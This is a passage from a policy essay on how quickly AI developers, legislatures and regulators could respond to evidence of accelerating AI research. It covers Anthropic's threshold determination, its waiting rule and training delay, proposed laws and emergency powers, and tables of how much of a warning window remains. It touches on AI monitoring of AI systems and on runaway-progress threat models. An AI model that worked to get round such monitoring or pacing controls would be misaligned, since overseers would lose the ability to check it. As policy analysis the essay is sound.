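- On 2 November it added that this had already happened to it in the past.
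- On 10 November, five days after METR's report, it said it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models and on its overall rate of progress.

Zinner found no separate announcement in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page. American securities law, which penalises false statements in a prospectus, therefore led Anthropic to disclose this determination before any AI law did. But the filing was meant to inform investors about risks to the company, and it doesn't include the names of the future models, how much acceleration Anthropic expects from them, or any dates.

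The trigger shortened only part of the response. It defined what Anthropic should look for, and because it included expectations, the company could act before the evidence was complete. METR had thought it plausible that the models of 15 July, 118 days before the announcement, had crossed the threshold. But according to Zinner, most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking they had not. After the announcement, Anthropic was still "evaluating the implications" of meeting its own threshold.

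Anthropic's policy calls for recording all critical AI development and using AI to search those records for suspicious behaviour by people or AI systems. It also calls for ambitious security research and systematic checks on models' goals. It doesn't require a pause, and stronger measures appear only as recommendations for the whole industry, which Anthropic says it can't commit to following alone. A trigger of this kind can speed up monitoring, but the company still has to decide separately whether to slow down.

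### What Anthropic did by the end of November

On 30 November, Anthropic CEO Amodei announced several measures, including a 14-day wait before the company uses a new frontier model to improve future ones (The Straits Times, *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*, 2026). The wait could grow over time. Anthropic also postponed the first long phase of training for its next model from November to January. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that dozens of technical staff had already moved to safety and security work and that more than 100 others were following. Anthropic had also set up restricted computing clusters to make its most sensitive models harder to steal.

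Amodei said no incident had prompted the postponement. That makes it different from the summer pauses, but it still may not have been a response to METR. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, which is very critical of Anthropic, points out that the 26 October filing had already disclosed a delay of more than a month. The stated reason then was to protect the model from theft.

Anthropic could track its own progress without METR. Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), published on 12 September, gave as its first reason for slowing down that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer. The private version of Anthropic's August risk report had already estimated the acceleration at just below a factor of 2. The public version was out on 14 August. Anthropic disclosed the postponement about ten weeks after that date and announced the waiting rule about fifteen weeks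 after it. If these were responses to acceleration, they took longer than the pauses after incidents.

Outsiders also have to trust Anthropic about how much it slowed down. Tech Trenches notes that nobody outside the company saw the original November date or will see the training start. It accepts that the schedule changed in some way, because lying about it in a prospectus would carry legal risk. Meanwhile, Anthropic released Mythos 5.2 and Fable 5.2 on 9 November, although it later paused general releases of new frontier models until it gets better at detecting misuse.

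In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, the mathematician Olle Häggström (2026) considers Anthropic's 14-day waiting rule far too short. He assumes for the sake of argument that AI would need six more generations after a takeoff begins to reach a dangerous level. Six waits would then total 84 days. The actual delay would probably be shorter, since Anthropic can keep using its older models for capability research during each wait.

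Amodei wants the law to require a longer wait, starting at 60 to 90 days, and that could matter much more. Suppose a developer has to wait before each new model helps to build the next, and the wait simply adds to the generation time:

| Generation time without a wait | With a 14-day wait | With a 90-day wait |
|---|---|---|
| 90 days | 104 days | 180 days |
| 30 days | 44 days | 120 days |
| 7 days | 21 days | 97 days |

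At today's generation times, the 14-day rule slows the loop by about 16%, but if generations shrank to a week, the rule would make each one three times as long. A 90-day wait would keep every generation longer than three months, which would probably keep the pace well below 10. But Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* describes the proposed wait as applying to a much more capable model. If so, a developer could avoid the wait by improving its models in many small steps, unless the law added those steps together.

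### Other companies and the government

Other responses to METR's finding were weaker. Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a repost and not a strong source. On the day of METR's report, Scripps News said the Trump administration was encouraging AI companies to police themselves.

In Congress, Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders already had a bill to ban superintelligent AI. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* reports that Casar promoted it again on the evening Amodei's essay came out. Regulators seem to have taken little new action in public. This is weak evidence about how governments would respond to a clearer warning, because less than a month had passed and officials may have been working in private. It does suggest that a published estimate of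 the pace of AI progress isn't enough on its own to prompt an official response.

### What the delays leave of a window

The next table subtracts the response delays from windows of 3, 12 and 36 months. It assumes that whoever responds hears the warning on the first day. A negative figure means the response takes effect after progress has run away.

| Response and its delay | Months left of 3 | Months left of 12 | Months left of 36 |
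|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's pause after 20 September (5 days) | 2.8 | 11.8 | 35.8 |
| OpenAI's pause after the Hugging Face attack (up to 1 month) | 2 | 11 | 35 |
| Anthropic's waiting rule (3.5 months) | −0.5 | 8.5 | 32.5 |
| Illinois audits, counted from signing (17 months) | −14 | −5 | 19 |
| New York's RAISE Act (22 months) | −19 | −10 | 14 |
| EU AI Act (63 months) | −60 | −51 | −27 |

Three months of warning is enough only for a developer's own decision. Twelve months gives the developer plenty of time to act, but a new law would be too late unless it took effect at least twice as fast as New York's. Thirty-six months is enough for a state law to take effect, but not for something as complicated as the EU AI Act.

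Warnings come with a delay, and METR published its finding 13 months after the change. If every warning took that long, a 12-month window would close before a developer could respond, even one that needed only five days. In a 36-month window, New York's law would take effect with one month left. A 13-month delay is too pessimistic an assumption for developers, who see their own data earlier, but about right for a legislature that waits for an independent report.

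The table also doesn't distinguish responses by how well they worked. OpenAI's pause took effect quickly, but it delayed only one company, by about two weeks. A slow law that binds every developer could do more than several fast pauses if it takes effect in time.

### Deciding in advance

Most of the legislative delay comes before anyone uses the law. If a government already has the power to stop a training run and has agreed on the evidence it needs, it can skip the years of drafting, voting and setting up an agency. If checking the evidence then takes three weeks and carrying out the order takes one, the government responds in a month and has 11 months left in a 12-month window. New York's process would have finished 10 months after that window closed.

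Chan and colleagues suggest preparations that would shorten different parts of the delay. Emergency plans and war games would help officials decide faster. Arrangements with data centre operators would let them pause particular AI research workloads without shutting down the whole site, so an order could take effect sooner. Tools for checking that companies comply would matter most if several developers or countries had to slow down together.

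Amodei's proposal would give regulators some of these powers. Diario TI reports that they could block the release, training or internal use of a model that posed an unacceptable risk. They could also stop developers from passing certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety. But Amodei leaves the values of these thresholds to a qualified agency. If that agency started choosing them only after an acceleration had begun, it would use up much of the time saved by already having the law.

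Emergency powers are some evidence that governments could move much faster than the legislative record suggests. Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italian users' data on 30 March 2023, ten days after a data leak at ChatGPT. OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in Italy and restored it four weeks later, after making changes. The authority could act so quickly because it already had staff and a law that let it give OpenAI binding orders.

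Aviation regulators can use such powers quickly, but they may wait for convincing evidence. After a Boeing 737 MAX crashed in Indonesia in October 2018, the US regulator let the type keep flying for more than four months. When another crashed in Ethiopia on 10 March 2019, the regulator grounded the aircraft within three days. It had the legal power to do so all along, but the evidence looked more convincing after the second crash.

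An acceleration in AI research might never produce anything as clear as a second crash. Emergency powers are therefore most useful if the evidence that justifies them is agreed beforehand and officials can get it quickly. Embedded evaluators could help officials get it, but Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thinks developers have not given evaluators the full employee-like access they promised, partly because developers want to protect their intellectual property.

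Powers that work within days are also easier to abuse. Chan and colleagues warn that a badly designed mechanism could let a government slow every company except one it favours. Requiring a court or a second agency to approve an order would reduce that risk but delay the response. A law could avoid most of that delay by letting an order take effect at once and expire after a few weeks unless approved.

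### Why competition, doubt and politics slow responses

A company that pauses alone may lose its lead. Amodei calls the six-week postponement very substantial because, as Mathur reports, leading American developers are often only a few months apart and usually six to twelve months ahead of Chinese ones. A six-week pause uses up half of a three-month lead.

A developer that pauses also falls further behind its rivals when progress is faster. If progress were ten times as fast as before, rivals would make more than a year's worth of progress at the old rate during a six-week pause. Developers would therefore be under the most pressure not to pause when there was the least time left. A law that binds every developer would remove much of this pressure within a country, which is one of Amodei's arguments for legislation. It wouldn't remove the fear of foreign competitors, which he gives as a reason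 for rejecting a full pause.

Anthropic's shares rose by about 7% on the morning that news of its six-week delay came out. Tech Trenches cautions that index funds had to buy the stock that day, so the rise is weak evidence of how investors viewed the delay. Still, it is some evidence that shareholders will tolerate a delay of that length.

Doubt about the signal gives everyone a reason to wait. A company that isn't sure whether it has crossed a threshold can commission another measurement, whereas OpenAI couldn't reasonably wait for a second attack on Hugging Face. But a two-week pause after a false alarm does little harm, so it makes sense to require less proof for short, reversible measures than for long ones.

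Political opposition comes from people who want different things. Casar wants to ban AI too powerful for people to control, while Amodei wants a speed limit. Freedom Bunker quotes the startup founder Brivael Le Pogam, who objects that Amodei's plan does nothing to ensure that the officials in charge can be trusted and would let the largest companies write rules that keep smaller ones out. The White House has preferred voluntary commitments. Any of these groups could slow a bill, even though most say AI is advancing dangerously fast or needs some outside check.

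There is also a dispute over whether a federal law should prevent states from passing their own. Amodei and Mowshowitz want federal rules to be a minimum that states can exceed. If Congress replaced state laws with a weaker federal one, it could cancel legal powers that had taken years to prepare. If Congress argues about this for long enough, the country will have only the state laws. A federal bill introduced on the day Amodei's essay was published and moving as fast as New York's would take effect around the end of September 2028.
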